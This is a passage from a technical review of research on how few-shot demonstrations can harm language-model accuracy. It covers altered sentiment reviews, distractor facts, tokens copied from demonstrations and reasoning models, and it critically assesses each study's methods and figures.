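The simplest test used SST-2, the film-review task. An original demonstration might read "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "positive". The altered version changes "can" to "can't" and the label to "negative", so both demonstrations are correctly labelled.

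Each prompt had 32 demonstrations. The researchers altered between 25% and 100% of them and averaged 100 random runs for each setting. As a control, they replaced the reviews with irrelevant facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The software allowed only the two labels as replies, so formatting errors could not lower accuracy.

The table gives the accuracy of ten of the 15 models on ordinary reviews, in per cent.

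| Model | No demonstrations | Intact | Half altered | All altered | All replaced by facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
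| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all 32 demonstrations altered, 12 of the 15 models scored below their zero-shot results, seven of them by more than 5 points. The smallest gaps mean little because the test set appears to be small. The zero-shot scores are consistent with 110 test sentences, which would make each sentence worth 0.9 points, and averaging 100 runs does not add test sentences. But Llama-2-7B scored 40 points below its zero-shot result, which is far too much to be noise.

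Altering a quarter of the demonstrations lowered no model's accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Larger models generally lost less, although Llama-2-70B lost more than Llama-2-13B.

The position of the altered demonstrations also affected accuracy, but the effect differed between models. With 28 altered demonstrations, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when they came last and 72.9% when their positions were random. The researchers took this as a sign that smaller models rely heavily on recent text. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83.4% when 24 altered demonstrations came first and 97.1% when they came last.

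### Whether the models expected a different kind of input

Qiu and colleagues argue that a model uses demonstrations to infer what kind of input to expect, as well as what the task is. They write its prediction as an average over hypotheses *h*:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) ≈ ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*) *q*(*h* | *D*) d*h*,

where *D* is the set of demonstrations and *q* is the probability the model gives each hypothesis after reading them. A hypothesis can cover the task, the type of sentence and the features that matter. Altered reviews leave the task unchanged but favour hypotheses that suit sentences like themselves. After 32 reviews that negate a word of praise or blame, a model might expect the same reversal in a plain review.

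For most models, the control with irrelevant facts rules out the simpler explanation that accuracy fell only because the models lacked useful reviews or no longer followed the task. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 4 points when facts replaced all the reviews, but 33 when the reviews were altered. The control is weaker evidence for Llama-2-7B, which lost 14 points with the facts alone, a third of its loss with the altered reviews.

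The control demonstrations are not correct, because a fact about the sun is neither positive nor negative. They teach the model almost nothing, whereas the altered reviews all bias it in the same direction. The difference is similar to that between answers replaced with "xxx" and answers that are consistently false.

A further test also altered the test reviews. If the account is right, altered demonstrations should help in this case. Accuracy was higher with altered demonstrations than with intact ones for 11 of the 15 models, rising from 48.0% to 88.7% for Llama-2-7B. But it fell from 46.1% to 28.8% for Gemma-4-2B and from 39.2% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-2B, which the account does not explain.

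Even the 11 successes have another possible explanation. The altered demonstrations pair words such as "wonderful" with the opposite of their usual labels. For a model that relies mainly on such words, these demonstrations work like flipped labels, although they are correct. That model would also do worse on ordinary reviews and better on altered ones.

Demonstrations with a negation that leaves the sentiment unchanged could help show whether accuracy falls because the meaning is reversed or because the kind of sentence is unfamiliar. One might read "I saw this in a cinema that isn't there any more, and the film is wonderful", with the label "positive". If 32 of these did not lower accuracy, the reversed meaning would be the cause.

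The researchers also derived a condition for negative utility. Let *m* be the share of the model's reliance on demonstrations that goes to altered ones, and *wᵢ* the share that goes to altered demonstration *i*. Removing it changes *m* to

(*m* − *wᵢ*) / (1 − *wᵢ*).

If 16 of 32 demonstrations are altered and all have equal weight, removing an altered one lowers *m* from 0.5 to 15/31, or about 0.48. If the error on ordinary reviews rises with *m*, the altered demonstration has negative utility. This follows from the assumption, so it is not independent evidence. The researchers also did not measure the weights.

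The formula also shows a weakness in the definition of utility. Removing demonstrations one at a time can miss harm that they all cause in the same way. When all 32 demonstrations are altered, *m* is 1 and stays at 1 after any one is removed, so each has an estimated utility of zero. Yet Llama-2-7B scored 40 points lower with these demonstrations than with none.

### Irrelevant facts and numbers

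In the logic and mathematics tests, the researchers added distractions to the demonstration questions but kept the original rationales and answers. If a logic demonstration included the fact that Alice is a famous musician, for example, they might add that Bob is one too. They also shuffled the facts. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and the test problems had no added distractions.

These are the accuracies on the hardest of three levels, in per cent, for seven of the 12 models:

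| Model | No demonstrations | Intact | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Most models still did much better with altered demonstrations than with none. Across all three levels, only Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B fell below zero-shot, and only on the hardest problems. Two of these three were already below it with intact demonstrations. On logic, then, the distractions usually made the demonstrations less useful without making them harmful. (The Qwen3.5 models ran without their thinking segment.)

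For word problems, the researchers added irrelevant quantities. A question about adding 7 marbles to 4 might also give the marbles' weight in kilograms. They tested only Llama-2 models, with 16 demonstrations and ten random runs:

| Problems | Model | Intact | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Llama-2-7B | 79.0% | 77.9% | 69.6% |
| Simple | Llama-2-13B | 77.4% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
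| Simple | Llama-2-70B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| Complex | Llama-2-7B | 50.5% | 45.1% | 28.2% |
| Complex | Llama-2-13B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Complex | Llama-2-70B | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost nearly half its accuracy on complex problems, while the larger models lost none. The results include no zero-shot scores, so they do not show whether the altered demonstrations were worse than no demonstrations.

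One possible cause is that the solutions in the altered demonstrations skip some of the numbers in the question. A weak model that imitates this might leave out numbers it needs. Counting the numbers missing from its replies would test this.

### A number copied from the demonstration

In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) traced the harm to individual tokens. In their main example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to answer a GSM8K question about Mary, who has 6 jars of sprinkles. Each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and a pan holds 12 cupcakes, so she needs 6 × 8 / 12 = 4 pans.

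The model answered correctly after one correct demonstration, about the cost of a bicycle. After another correct demonstration, about a girl with 5 jars that each hold 160 quarters, it wrote that Mary had 6 × 160 = 960 sprinkles and gave the wrong answer, 10 pans.

The researchers traced the source of the 160 by combining the model's attention weights with a measure of how strongly each weight affected the next token. Normally, a token gathers information from earlier tokens as it passes through the layers, so "160" comes to represent the quarters in one particular jar. Here it had gathered very little before it influenced the reply, so the model treated it as a number without context.

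Their remedy, Few-shot Attention Intervention (FAI), detects such isolated tokens while the model runs. For the *k*-th token of a demonstration, it measures the token's attention to itself, averaged over the heads of a layer. If this is above 1/*k*, roughly the token's share if attention were spread evenly, FAI blocks the reply's attention to that token in that layer. On GSM8K, it blocked about 25 of a demonstration's 161 tokens, most often mathematical symbols.

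With four demonstrations, FAI raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.32% to 71.24% on GSM8K, a gain of 12 problems. On AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose from 40.94% to 46.85%, a gain of 15 problems. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 91.28%.

Blocking every token in the demonstrations also reduced the distraction, but the model then wrote out its reasoning less often and failed more of the problems it could otherwise solve reliably. The same demonstration can evidently both help and distract a model at the same time.

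Yan and colleagues also ran the GSM8K test 45 times, each time with a different demonstration. The average score was 67.7%, and the best and worst runs were about 4 points apart. Yet 1,121 of the 1,319 problems were answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Instability alone could account for many of these, since a problem that fails on 3% of prompts for any reason has a 75% chance of failing at least once in 45 runs.

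The researchers then read 180 errors on problems that the model usually solved:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Information copied from the demonstration | 17 |
| Miscalculation | 41 |
| Wrong reasoning step | 57 |
| Endless repetition | 65 |

They estimated that distraction caused about 60% of these errors. Visible copying accounts for 9%, and the rest of the estimate relies on attention patterns in a few dozen replies. The estimate also applies only to problems the model normally gets right, where the prompt is a more likely cause of failure than it is for hard problems.

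Some of these errors come at the end of a reply, after the model has reasoned correctly. In the printed example of copying, the model correctly works out that schools sent 48 people to a tournament, then adds a sentence from the demonstration about two writers who needed 39 months. In the example of repetition, it gives the correct answer, 100 barrels, then keeps repeating it alongside a speed from the demonstration.

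### Reasoning models and few-shot prompts

The strongest warnings against demonstrations concern reasoning models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's performance, but they gave no figures for the drop. They advised users to describe the problem and the output format instead of giving examples.

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar effect in OpenAI's o1-preview, in *From Medprompt to o1*. Five demonstrations significantly lowered its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The effect varied across several medical benchmarks, but on average accuracy fell.

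*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence that correct demonstrations themselves lower accuracy. Models had a trivial task, naming the winner of a penalty shootout with unusual rules, such as a point for every miss. They generally scored lower with three correct demonstrations than with none. But the few-shot questions came from the harder half of the zero-shot ones, which by itself would lower the score of any model that had made mistakes.

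In *From Harm to Help*, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of such losses by prompting models with DeepSeek-R1's solutions to similar problems. One demonstration lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. They propose that models fail to transfer the useful part of a method and copy steps from problems that only look the same.

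Their example of copying is weak because the copied idea is correct. The test problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model took the idea of two groups of digits that each sum to 18 from the demonstration, which the researchers call a mistake. But divisibility by 11 requires the sums of alternate digits to differ by 0, 11 or 22. The digits sum to 36, which is even, so the difference can't be 11. A difference of 22 would leave one group with a sum of 7, but four different digits from 1 to 8 sum to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18, and any error is in another step.

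A second example, about choosing chairs in a row, is more convincing. In the problem, a chair can't be chosen if both its neighbours are also chosen. The model instead applied the rule that no two adjacent chairs can be chosen, which matches the constraint in the demonstration.

Wang and colleagues then had models compare the two problems, extract a general lesson, and solve the new problem without seeing the demonstrated solution. With some self-correction added, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.0% zero-shot to 60.0%. But the method calls the model many times. Taking the most common answer from 32 attempts without demonstrations gave 62.0%, so the extra computation may explain much of the gain.

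Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, dispute that demonstrations harm reasoning models. They tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. Five demonstrations raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 43.3%, and one demonstration raised it to 56.7%.

This is weak evidence against the warning because the starting accuracy was low. Ge and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.7% without demonstrations and 20.0% with five, but Wang and colleagues got 42.0% from the same model without any, on the following year's competition. In Ge and colleagues' zero-shot runs, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 self-corrections (such as "Wait") per problem, which suggests that many replies were stuck in a loop. Five demonstrations cut the average to 2.6, so they may have helped mainly by getting the model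 to finish its reply.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter model support this reading. Its prompts used the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:", and it had by far the best zero-shot score on AIME 2024, 36.7%. Adding five demonstrations lowered that score to 23.3% and also lowered the model's accuracy on three of the other five benchmarks.

### Stable scores and hidden effects

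A model that loses accuracy because of its demonstrations is not ignoring them, so these losses are further evidence against the general claim by Cheng and colleagues. Some large models did keep the same score on ordinary film reviews, whatever the demonstrations contained, but this does not show that they ignored them. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, had these accuracies in the tests by Qiu and colleagues:

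| Demonstrations | Ordinary test reviews | Altered test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 79.1% |
| 32 intact | 100.0% | 37.3% |
| 32 altered | 100.0% | 99.2% |

On altered reviews, the model's accuracy changes by 62 points depending on which correct demonstrations it is given, and with the intact ones it scores 42 points below zero-shot. The model seems not to use the demonstrations on ordinary reviews, which were too easy to reveal this effect.

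The same could be true of GSM8K, where strong models score almost the same with and without demonstrations. An equivalent test would give a model ordinary GSM8K demonstrations, then problems that look similar but need a different method.
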